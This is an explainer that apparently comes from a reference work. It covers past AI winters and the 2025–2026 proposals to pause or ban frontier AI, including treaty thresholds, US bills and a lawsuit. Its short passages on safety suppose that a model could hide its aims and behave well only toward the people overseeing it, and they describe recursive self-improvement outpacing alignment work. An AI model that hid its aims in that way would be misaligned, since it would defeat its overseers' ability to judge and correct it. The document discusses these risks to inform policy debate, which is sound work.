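# Strict regulation or a halt: the arguments over a deliberate AI winter

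## What is an AI winter, and what is being proposed now?

An AI winter is a period in which funding for artificial intelligence (AI) research falls sharply, along with interest in the field. People usually count two, one starting in the mid-1970s and the other in the late 1980s. Both began when funders lost patience with researchers who had promised machines they could not yet build. The historian Thomas Haigh disputes the first winter, arguing in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM) that the research community grew steadily through the 1970s.

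AI companies are now improving their systems so fast that some researchers, campaigners and company heads doubt anyone can keep them safe. They want governments or the companies themselves to hold back development. The strictest proposal is a binding halt. If such a halt also drained money and interest from the field, the result would be a deliberate AI winter, caused by policy.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a worldwide slowdown in AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed, Isaac (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*. But Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, found that some other technology leaders resented the suggestion that a company could not keep its own systems safe.

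### Where the term comes from

The phrase "AI winter" was first recorded at the 1984 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Haigh, in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM), writes that the meeting was starting to feel like a trade show, full of start-ups selling expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge as rules. One panel discussed what would happen if the AI boom ended, and McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) published the transcript as *The Dark Ages of AI*.

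Drew McDermott, the Yale computer scientist who moderated, opened by describing a worst case five years ahead. The Strategic Computing Initiative, a large US military research program, would collapse when its self-driving vehicles failed to move. Japan would drop its rival Fifth Generation computer project, every start-up would fail, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects because nobody would fund anything connected with AI. McDermott added that some people already called this condition the "AI Winter", an allusion to nuclear winter, the global cooling that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. McDermott did not think the scenario likely, but by Haigh's account it was coming true before the decade ended.

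*AI Winter*, an encyclopedia entry (Umbrello, 2021), credits the term to the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, though Minsky was not on the panel. The entry also describes a domino effect, taken from Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI, in which cynicism spreads from researchers to the mass media and then to funding bodies. People often mistake this for the panel's prediction, but the transcript does not support that reading. Schank, who was on the panel, called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". He said large corporations were filling their AI groups with people who had barely studied the subject. He expected those groups to disappoint and company presidents to complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense.

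John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University doubted that disappointment would end funding at all. Customers might overestimate what AI could do, underestimate how much training its builders needed, or expect every project to succeed and every finished system to be free of mistakes. In each case, he argued, they would become better informed and keep paying as long as some systems proved useful. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University expected an "AI dusk", a bubble that shrank without bursting. The panel that made the term "AI winter" famous did not agree on how a winter begins or whether one was coming.

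### Winters that happen and winters that people choose

Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, describes an AI winter as the bust that follows a boom, a time of "decline, pessimism, and low funding." *The prospect of an AI winter* gives a measurable definition, a fall of at least half in annual global investment in AI. Under either definition, a winter can happen without anyone deciding to cause it. Investors and agencies withdraw for their own reasons, and anyone who still has money may continue the work.

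In a halt, by contrast, money and interest may be plentiful, but a rule forbids one particular use of them. Either a halt or a winter can therefore happen without the other. If governments banned the training of stronger models while companies went on selling the ones they had, investment might hold up, and there would be no winter in Garvey's sense. But investment might also collapse, since many investors are paying for the next model rather than the present one.

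An accidental winter could make a deliberate halt harder to achieve. *What happens if we have another AI winter* quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who expects that after a crash, people who had warned about AI would look like alarmists and policy change would be harder for some years.

Hardly anyone has asked for an "AI winter" in those words. The phrase appears in *Will humans deliberately cause an AI winter?*, a question on the forecasting site Manifold, where users bet play money on whether intentional action will stall AI capabilities for at least 12 months. These bets are predictions, and users can bet on an outcome they dread. Stephen Diehl comes closest to wishing for a winter in *It Would Be Good if the AI Bubble Burst*. Diehl wants a market crash, though, and proposes no policy to cause it. The argument also rests partly on a slowdown in AI progress, a point that the models of 2026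 have plainly made out of date.

People who want AI development stopped have tended to use the image of summer rather than winter. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the open letter that began the modern debate, closes with the hope of a long "AI summer". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of stopping, used the same image on a podcast, saying that the seeds are in the ground and that we should wait and reap the rewards of existing technology, with no larger training runs. *AI Summer Harvest*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds the economic argument that a company gains nothing by enlarging its models faster than the economy can turn them into products, just as a farmer gains nothing by sowing faster than he can harvest. These advocates call their actual demands a pause, moratorium or ban.

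### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Companies build frontier models in four steps, and the proposals differ mainly in which step they would restrict.

An AI developer first buys or rents specialized chips, often tens of thousands of them, and runs them in data centers. The developer then gathers data: text, computer code, images and, increasingly, problems with answers that a computer can check.

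The training run then starts with a model whose parameters are a huge set of random numbers. The training software feeds in a passage, compares the model's prediction of the next fragment with the real one, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error slightly. It repeats this over trillions of fragments, for weeks or months. Further training on worked examples, human ratings and practice problems turns the text predictor into a system that follows instructions and carries out tasks.

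The fourth step is release. The company tests the model and sells access to it, or publishes the parameters so that anyone can run a copy. Once the parameters are public, nobody can withdraw them.

Many proposals set their limits in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a standard language model a common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × fragments of training text

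so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments takes about 6 × 10^24 operations. An outsider can also estimate the figure from the hardware. Suppose a company has 30,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and keeps them busy 40 percent of the time. Together they perform 1.2 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 in a little over three months. That makes compute a convenient thing to regulate. It is an imperfect one, because it measures effort and not ability. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less compute, lets stronger and stronger models slip under a fixed limit.

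The case for restricting any of these steps rests largely on the problem of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Good behavior during training does not prove that a model has the aims its developers wanted. The stakes are higher with superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all mental work. They are higher still with recursive self-improvement, in which developers use AI models to build more capable models, which then do the same. Each round could be shorter than the last, leaving less time for work on alignment. The process could also happen entirely inside a company, where a rule that applied only at release would not cover it.

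### The open letter of March 2023

Before 2023, even people who feared advanced AI seldom discussed stopping it. In AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace wrote that their usual answer was "of course not", and that they then dropped the subject. Grace thought the first guess should instead be a strong "probably".

The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published an open letter on March 22, 2023, asking all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that month. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make a complying system safe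 "beyond a reasonable doubt", and policymakers would develop new regulators, audits and liability law. The letter has 31,810 signatures. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the institute added that it was not asking for a ban on all AI research or on systems already on the market.

The laboratories went on to train stronger models, and no government imposed the moratorium. A former Google employee who supported the letter wrote at the time, in The Conversation's *I used to work at Google and now I’m an AI researcher*, that the industry showed no sign of slowing down.

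Even the letter's sympathizers had doubts about its terms. Later in 2023 the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing AI among people who all considered the technology dangerous. *Pause For Thought*, an account of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the organizers could not find anyone to defend a plain six-month pause. Most thought the pause would have changed nothing, because companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big training run. Chips would keep improving in the meantime, and rivals who ignored the request would catch up. According to the same account, the letter was a compromise between firmer positions, and people signed it to show support for one of those. Since nobody tried a halt, the letter's failure is poor evidence on whether one can work.

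### Four positions

David Manheim, who argued in that debate for a pause tied to regulation, came away surprised at how misleading the terms were. Many opponents, he thought, were rejecting something other than what supporters had in mind. Four positions cover most of what people now propose:

- Light-touch regulation relies on existing law, liability and voluntary standards, with few or no rules specific to AI.
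- Strict regulation means binding rules under which development continues but a regulator can test, delay or block a model.
- Pacing limits how fast capabilities advance while development continues.
- A halt is a binding stop to developing AI above a set level, either for a fixed term (a pause) or until a condition is met (a moratorium).

| Position | What continues by default | Who must prove what | Step restricted | What ends the restriction |
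|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-touch regulation | All development and release | Injured people or public authorities must prove harm or a breach of existing law | None in advance; liability mostly follows release | There is none to end |
| Strict regulation | Development that satisfies the regulator | The developer must show that a particular model is safe enough | Training or release of the most capable models | The regulator approves that model; the rules remain |
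| Pacing | Development at a limited speed | Developers must show that safety work is keeping up | The rate at which training runs raise capability | Risk prevention catches up |
| Halt | Use of existing models, and research below the set level | In a pause, nobody; in a moratorium, those who want to resume must show that the condition holds | Training above the set level, and in some versions the supply of chips | The term runs out or the condition comes true |

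The third column matters most when the evidence is thin, because whoever carries the burden of proof then loses. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals on extinction risk, proposes that companies should have to demonstrate that a critical system is safe before developing it, rather than regulators or auditors having to demonstrate that it is dangerous. The Future of Life Institute sets a higher bar in its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which has 134,015 signatures. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence at least until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably.

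In practice the rows can overlap. A regulator who approves almost nothing has in effect imposed a halt, and *Pause For Thought* offers San Francisco's record on new housing as a model of what that might look like. Pacing is easier to distinguish from a halt, because Amodei expects progress under pacing to "still seem fast". Vennavally-Rao (2026) interviewed David Krueger, a Montreal-based AI researcher, for *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’* two days after Amodei's essay appeared. Krueger thinks slowing down is not enough to avert disaster. If a certain level of capability is deadly without better alignment, reaching that level more slowly helps only if the alignment work is finished first.

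Manheim concluded that the disagreement was mostly about predictions rather than values. Those who expected alignment to go well opposed a pause, and most of those who expected it to go badly were open to evidence that a specific system was safe. Agreeing on what would count as such evidence is harder. Nora Belrose, who argued against pausing, pointed to developers' success in getting language models to behave as asked. Others replied that a model with hidden aims would also behave well toward the people who had power over it.

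## What caused the AI winters of the past?

In the past AI winters, researchers promised a machine, a few government agencies or companies funded it, and most of the funding stopped after someone checked the results. This happened to machine translation in the 1960s, university AI research in Britain and the United States in the 1970s, and expert systems in the late 1980s. The cuts varied a good deal in size and cause, but safety played no part in them.

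### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

On January 7, 1954, IBM and Georgetown University publicly demonstrated a computer that translated Russian into English. The program knew 250 words, and its builders had chosen the sentences it translated. US agencies wanted to read large amounts of Soviet scientific writing, and for about a decade the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency funded more ambitious systems.

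In 1964, at the agencies' request, the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to judge the results. In *Language and Machines* (1966), the committee put total government spending at $19,806,696, including $11.9 million from the Department of Defense. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks the true figure for American research on machine translation was nearer $12–13 million. The committee's total included its own $59,000 budget, $1.4 million for linguistics at the University of Pennsylvania that even contemporaries did not consider machine translation, and large Air Force grants spent partly on computer equipment.

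By the mid-1960s several machine translation systems could attempt real scientific articles. ALPAC printed four systems' translations of the same Russian paper on space biology. One rendered "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets", and another produced "cages of different fabrics" where the author meant cells of different tissues. Many words have several meanings, and a human translator picks the right one by knowing what the sentence is about, which the programs did not. Some printed the alternatives side by side, so a list of seeds included "onion/bow".

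The American Institutes for Research tested how well people could use the output of the Air Force's translation system, and compared them with readers of an ordinary human translation of the same documents.

| Subject and version | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw machine output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, corrected by an editor | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
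| Earth sciences, raw machine output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, corrected by an editor | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Machine translation also cost more than human translation. The Air Force system cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, including editing, while outside contractors charged $33. A government translation service charged $16 per 1,000 English words. That service had 4,000 translators under contract but needed only about 300 in an average month, so ALPAC found no shortage of translators for machines to relieve. The government spent about $13 million a year on all its translation, and it had spent more than that on machine translation research.

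The committee concluded that no system could translate general scientific text without human help and that "none is in immediate prospect". It still wanted some research to continue, and Pierce, the chairman, recommended $2.5–3 million a year for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. The academy added a letter with this advice because some people feared that officials who read only the report would cut that work too.

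According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial US funding for machine translation for about twenty years, and people in the field kept quiet about their interest in it for years afterwards. Hutchins also shows that the decline had begun earlier. Georgetown received no money after 1963, and Harvard's project ended in 1964, but groups at Wayne State University and the University of Texas carried on into the 1970s.

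Hutchins accepts that the translations were poor but objects to ALPAC's argument that the 1954 samples read better than the 1964 output, as if the field had gone backward. The 1954 program could handle only a restricted set of sentences, while the later ones had to translate articles that nobody had prepared for them. Hutchins also faults the committee for considering only American officials and scientists who needed to read Russian, and ignoring the needs of international business. ALPAC's verdict was as much about value for money as about what computers could do, and the committee conceded that a pressing need for machine translation might have changed its attitude.

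### The Lighthill report

In Britain, a single funder could do most of the damage to AI research. John McCarthy's *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* describes the Science Research Council as the main funder of British university science. By the early 1970s the council was receiving more and more applications for AI work, and researchers at Edinburgh and Sussex were asking for expensive American computers. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who had never worked in AI, for an independent opinion.

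Lighthill spent two months on his report. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) found his bill in the archives, for 39 days at £12.60 a day, and also found that the council that commissioned the report had given him a preliminary steer. Haigh goes further in Communications of the ACM, writing that the council commissioned it specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI center in the country. Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, is more cautious and says the report's independence is debated. All three accounts make it hard to treat Lighthill's conclusions as a neutral assessment of AI.

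The council published the survey with comments from four other researchers in Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973). Lighthill approved of using computers to automate particular jobs and to model the brain, though he thought both had achieved less than people had hoped. He saw much less reason to fund the work meant to connect the two, which he called "building robots". This work included programs that played games or moved imaginary blocks around a table. He doubted that AI was a single field without it.

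Lighthill blamed many of the disappointments on the combinatorial explosion. Suppose a problem offers b choices at every step and the solution lies d steps away. A program that tries everything may have to examine

b × b × … × b = b^d

sequences of choices. With ten choices at each step, a solution ten steps away means up to ten billion sequences. A computer a thousand times faster would get only three steps further in the same time. A method that works on a toy problem can therefore fail on a slightly larger one, and waiting for better hardware hardly helps.

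Programmers got around the combinatorial explosion by supplying rules of thumb, or heuristics, that eliminated most of the choices in advance. Lighthill praised DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, for the detailed chemistry its developers had put into it. But he saw this as a setback for AI's larger ambitions, since the intelligence had come from people. He was also reacting to promises scientists were still making. In 1972, some had written to him that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000.

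Michie defended the Edinburgh work and asked for more money. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked in the same department, sided with Lighthill. McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI laboratory, objected to the whole classification. In a passage that Agar quotes, he wrote that if one takes it seriously, most AI researchers "lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately".

Funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly, according to Bushell, though a few universities, including Edinburgh, continued some work. The next large effort came after a review meeting in September 1982 led to AI's inclusion in Alvey, a government computing program. Lighthill never accepted that he had done harm. In a 1982 letter that Agar cites, he insisted that the reorganization after his report had helped AI flourish at Edinburgh.

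### The US defense agency asks for results

In the United States, the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, as Haigh relates in Communications of the ACM. Most of the money went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Stanford. ARPA did not require laboratories to compete for it or to promise specific results.

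Congress ended that arrangement for reasons that had little to do with AI. During the Vietnam War, many politicians and academics worried that the military had too much influence over universities, and Congress barred ARPA from funding research without a direct military purpose. Haigh dates the law to 1973, while other accounts point to the Mansfield Amendment of 1969. ARPA became DARPA, with the "D" standing for "Defense", and the National Science Foundation took on more responsibility for basic research. Researchers who had been free to follow their curiosity now had to explain how their work would benefit the military.

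AI researchers had also made things worse for themselves by promising too much. In 1971 DARPA began a five-year program on speech recognition, hoping for a system that could obey a pilot's spoken commands. The Carnegie Mellon team produced one that understood people only if they kept to a restricted order of words. In the usual telling, DARPA felt cheated and in 1974 canceled a contract worth $3 million a year, although the program's teams still demonstrated their systems in 1976. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec later told the writer Daniel Crevier that laboratories fell short of what they had promised, felt unable to promise less in the next proposal, and so promised more.

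### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

The standard account treats these cuts together as the first AI winter, usually dated from 1974 to 1980. Haigh thinks this account comes more from online summaries than from scholarship. His best evidence, published in Communications of the ACM, is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the ACM, the main American computing society. SIGART had 1,241 members when the Lighthill report came out in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, when the winter should have been at its worst, it had 3,500, or one in eleven ACM members.

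General growth in computing explains some of this. The number of computer science degrees US universities awarded each year rose about sixfold during the decade, from 2,388 to 15,121. But between 1969 and 1978 the ACM grew by less than half while SIGART grew more than fivefold, so AI was becoming more popular even among people already in the profession. Haigh also finds that books used the phrase "artificial intelligence" increasingly often through the 1970s.

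Haigh suggests that the story of a winter survived because the researchers who felt the cuts most were also the people likeliest to give speeches and write memoirs. They worked at the few famous laboratories that had received the large defense contracts. Elsewhere, universities were still hiring AI researchers and starting courses.

Joining a society is cheap, though, so membership shows interest rather than research funding. If a winter requires both funding and interest to fall sharply, then by Haigh's evidence the 1970s were not a winter, because interest rose. Britain and some elite American laboratories did have severe funding cuts. Haigh considers it unclear whether Lighthill's attack on one controversial laboratory had much effect abroad, and the American law would have tightened DARPA's spending even without that attack.

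### Expert systems and the crash of the late 1980s

There is no such argument about the next downturn, which began with DENDRAL, the program Lighthill had praised. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, one of its creators, was not disappointed that it needed human knowledge, and he proposed to collect that knowledge and sell it.

To build an expert system, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote down the specialist's reasoning as if-then rules, and ran the rules on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules behind it and asked the specialist what was wrong. Feigenbaum claimed that a program with a few hundred well-chosen rules could perform as well as a highly skilled professional.

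The showpiece was XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used to check that customers' orders specified computers that would work. Its first version had 480 rules. Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that the company boasted XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. By 1985 corporate spending on AI had passed $1 billion. MIT researchers founded two companies to build Lisp machines, expensive workstations with processors designed for Lisp, the programming language most American AI researchers used.

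Governments also invested in AI in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, which set out to build computers that people could address in ordinary language. Feigenbaum warned Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles, and called for a national program on the scale of the space shuttle. DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, Britain started Alvey, and European countries set up a joint program called ESPRIT.

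DARPA sold its Strategic Computing initiative to Congress with promises of direct military uses. The plan assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision needed only faster computers to work on a large scale. The agency chose a self-driving land vehicle as a test and abandoned it at the end of 1987. Although work on speech recognition had gone well, DARPA's leaders lost interest in the larger plan, and the government was already cutting budgets. According to the program's historians, whom Haigh quotes, the leaders chose to "sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet" and turned to high-speed numerical computing. Japan's project also fell short and had dropped its original goals by the 1990s.

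The commercial systems had a different problem. Their if-then rules covered only the situations their developers had thought of. An unusual case might match no rule, or the wrong one, and the program could not detect that the case was outside what its rules covered. New products and procedures also required new rules, which could conflict with existing ones. By 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Companies that had bought the technology to save on scarce experts had to hire even scarcer AI specialists.

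Adding more rules did not solve this. In the 1980s Douglas Lenat began Cyc, an attempt to write down enough everyday knowledge for a program to learn the rest by reading. He expected the initial work to take about 2,000 person-years. By 2017 Cyc had 24.5 million rules and was still nowhere near general intelligence, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*.

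By 1987, general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems could run Lisp well for less money than specialized Lisp machines, and some desktop computers were becoming just as powerful. Customers no longer had a reason to buy the specialized hardware, and an industry worth half a billion dollars collapsed within about a year.

IEEE Spectrum blames the crash of expert systems on their dependence on Lisp machines. Haigh puts more weight on the shortage of people who could maintain the rules, which seems the better explanation. Cheap computers ruined the makers of Lisp machines, but they should have helped anyone with an expert system worth keeping, since the software could move to the new machines. Relational databases also came out of university and corporate laboratories and went on sale at about the same time, and companies such as Oracle made a fortune from them. Unlike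 an expert system, a database could be used without employing a team to keep rewriting it.

One contributor to *Comments on Martin Lam's article* quotes a July 1990 Wall Street Journal headline about the AI industry's "Slow Growth, Big Cutbacks". Ted Senator, in *Implications for AI Research*, observes that commercial potential drives AI booms, but the busts also reduce research funding. In this bust, grants became harder to win, leaving fewer openings for graduate students and young researchers.

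### What carried on, and how long recovery took

In *Between the Booms*, an article in Communications of the ACM, Haigh found that attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its low point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s, about 25 years after the peak. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, between 1995 and 2010. The winter was not universal. Haigh found no sign that universities dropped their AI courses, and in South Korea AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

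Much of the work continued under other names. Software companies in the 1990s sold rule-based automation as "business logic", and network security relied on it too. Other researchers had never called their work AI. From the 1970s, Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM worked on speech recognition without trying to encode knowledge of grammar or meaning. The group collected a huge amount of English text, including 100 million words that IBM had transcribed while defending itself in antitrust cases, and calculated how likely each word was to follow another. When a sound was unclear, the program used those odds to choose among the possible words.

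By 1984 IBM's system could transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe took all night to process each sentence. In the late 1980s the company applied similar statistical methods to translation, with similar success. ALPAC's witnesses had believed that a machine had to understand a text to translate it well. IBM made progress without solving that problem, by using far more text and computing power than anyone had in 1966.

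Neural networks were out of favor for even longer. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the Perceptron, a machine that learned to recognize simple images by adjusting 512 numerical weights. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that a network with one layer of weights could not recognize many kinds of pattern. Extra layers removed this limitation, but researchers needed a practical way to work out which weights had caused an error. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams drew wide attention to backpropagation, a method that works backward through the layers from the error in the output to calculate how much to change each weight.

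AI's leading laboratories took little part in this revival. Rumelhart was a psychologist, Hinton moved to Toronto, and researchers at Bell Labs trained networks to read handwritten digits. Banks used these networks to process checks from 1996. In 2012 Hinton and two students entered a neural network called AlexNet in an image recognition contest and beat every rival by a wide margin. They ran it on graphics processors, which provided cheap computing power. The basic training method was by then a quarter of a century old, and Haigh stresses that it needed large amounts of data and computing power to work well.

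### Losing a funder and facing a ban

Haigh argues that early AI depended so heavily on a few government officials because a handful of laboratories did most of the work, needed large and costly computers, and had produced almost nothing that a business would buy. To do well, the laboratories had to persuade rich sponsors that a spectacular success was near. A sponsor who stopped believing this could end a project by declining to renew a grant. The British council could cut funding this way without a new law, inspectors or an agreement with other countries.

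Governments that wanted a halt today would be in a weaker position, because private companies pay for frontier models and sell them to a great many customers. Refusing a grant would not stop a training run, so governments would have to forbid it and then check that companies obeyed.

A deliberate halt would also have the opposite cause from the earlier winters. ALPAC and Lighthill concluded that the machines did not do what their builders had promised. Once funders and scientists believed this, few had much reason to continue, and embarrassment put off many of those who did. People who call for a halt now do so because AI works and is improving quickly. The stronger their case, the more a company or country could gain by continuing in secret. Disbelief kept most people away during the earlier winters, so the length of those winters is weak evidence that a ban would last.

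The winters are evidence that AI research can continue when money becomes scarce. Small groups went on improving neural networks for decades, mostly outside the famous AI laboratories. Meanwhile, other industries paid for faster and cheaper chips for purposes unrelated to AI, and progress was sudden once researchers ran neural networks on them. A halt that restricted only the largest training runs could allow both kinds of work to continue.

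## What do calls for a halt ask for, and on what grounds?

Advocates of a halt disagree about what should stop and what would allow it to start again. Five proposals from October 2025 to November 2026 cover most of the range of positions: a public statement, a draft treaty, two bills in the US Congress and a lawsuit. Most of the people behind them fear losing control of AI, but some also want to protect jobs, keep electricity bills down or preserve the public's right to decide.

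### Five proposals

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 is one sentence long and sets no technical limit. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* describes the organizers' worries, which range from the loss of jobs and civil liberties to human extinction. The organizers want to keep AI tools that help people.

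Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, worked out what such a prohibition might involve. The treaty drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have the United States and China lead a worldwide coalition against large training runs and some kinds of AI research.

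In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the construction of AI data centers, as Noor reported in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. On September 3 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

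On November 12, Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, asking a California court to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026).

| Proposal | What stops | Threshold | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | No number | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support |
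| MIRI draft treaty | Large training runs worldwide, and research toward superintelligence | 10^24 operations; approval and monitoring from 10^22 | Proven alignment methods and other safeguards, possibly after decades |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence, and for a time all advanced AI development | Human-level ability across a broad range of tasks for the ban; no number for the pause | The ban is permanent; the pause ends when a new regulator has rules and a review process |
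| Data center bill | Building or upgrading AI data centers in the United States | Any site used for AI at scale, and some others above 20 megawatts | One or more new laws covering safety, jobs, energy and local consent |
| Non-profits' lawsuit | More capable models at five companies, and research that AI runs by itself | The companies' best models on the filing date | A court lifts the order |

### Where the limits would fall

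Only the MIRI draft sets its limits in training compute. It would ban training any model with more than 10^24 operations and require official approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Both figures are well below the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using these models but couldn't train new ones on the same scale.

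The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. The H100 is a widely used AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. A rough calculation shows why the number is so small. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and is busy 40 percent of the time, 16 chips perform

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second.

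An unmonitored cluster would reach 10^22 operations in about 18 days but would need about five years to reach 10^24. Its operator could therefore get around the approval rule fairly easily but would struggle to train a banned model.

If research continued, this limit would weaken every year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold annually. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would fit under the 10^24 limit in a little over four years. One discovery could bring that date forward. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

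The draft therefore also bans research that leads toward superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. It exempts narrow applications such as self-driving cars. The authors admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they think a ban could work here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

The treaty would stay in force until alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Other possible conditions for lifting it include strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build superintelligence carefully. No government is ready to sign such a treaty, so Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions in stages.

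Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would cover much more than its name suggests. Superintelligence usually means AI that greatly exceeds people's abilities, but the bill would also ban any system that matches people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. On a plain reading, that might include models already on sale. A new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20 years in prison, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

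The pause in the same bill is milder. It would end once the new agency has safety rules and a way to review models, whether or not anyone has solved alignment. Development not covered by the ban would then continue under strict regulation. Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Sanders had quoted in support, replied that a pause needs a clearer purpose than that.

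The data center bill restricts buildings but not training, so a company could keep training stronger models at its existing sites as long as it did not upgrade those sites. The draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) would block construction until Congress passes at least one new law that meets a long list of conditions. The government would have to approve AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers and share the industry's wealth with the public. New data centers could not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and nearby communities could refuse them. Congress has passed little AI regulation so far, so a moratorium with this many conditions could last a very long time.

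According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the non-profits want a court to bar the companies in the case from developing or deploying models more capable than those they had on the day of the filing. The order would also bar them from letting AI systems run research into more capable ones. A judge would have to decide what counts as more capable, and companies outside the case could still build such models.

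The plaintiffs rely on a California law against unfair competition and also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports their claim that the threat from AI has forced them to divert resources from other work. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices the plaintiffs consider unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and any attempt to develop superintelligence.

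State governments have asked courts for less than a full halt. Florida wants a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states want to bar the company from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values, Claims Journal reports.

### The safety argument

The safety case for a halt has four premises and a conclusion:

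1. AI capabilities are growing faster than people's ability to check what a model will do.
2. Nobody can predict the level of capability at which catastrophic danger begins.
3. Some failures would be permanent.
4. AI now speeds up its own development, so people may have little time to react to a warning.
5. Governments should therefore set a limit early, and set it low.

The strongest argument for a halt is that an AI failure could be permanent. Engineers made boilers and aircraft safer partly by studying explosions and crashes. If people could recover from every AI failure, developers could learn the same way, and poor testing would be a reason for care rather than for a halt. But nobody could learn from a failure that left no survivors. Small risks also add up. Suppose, for illustration, that each new generation of models had an independent 2 percent chance of causing a permanent catastrophe.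 Over ten generations, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 percent.

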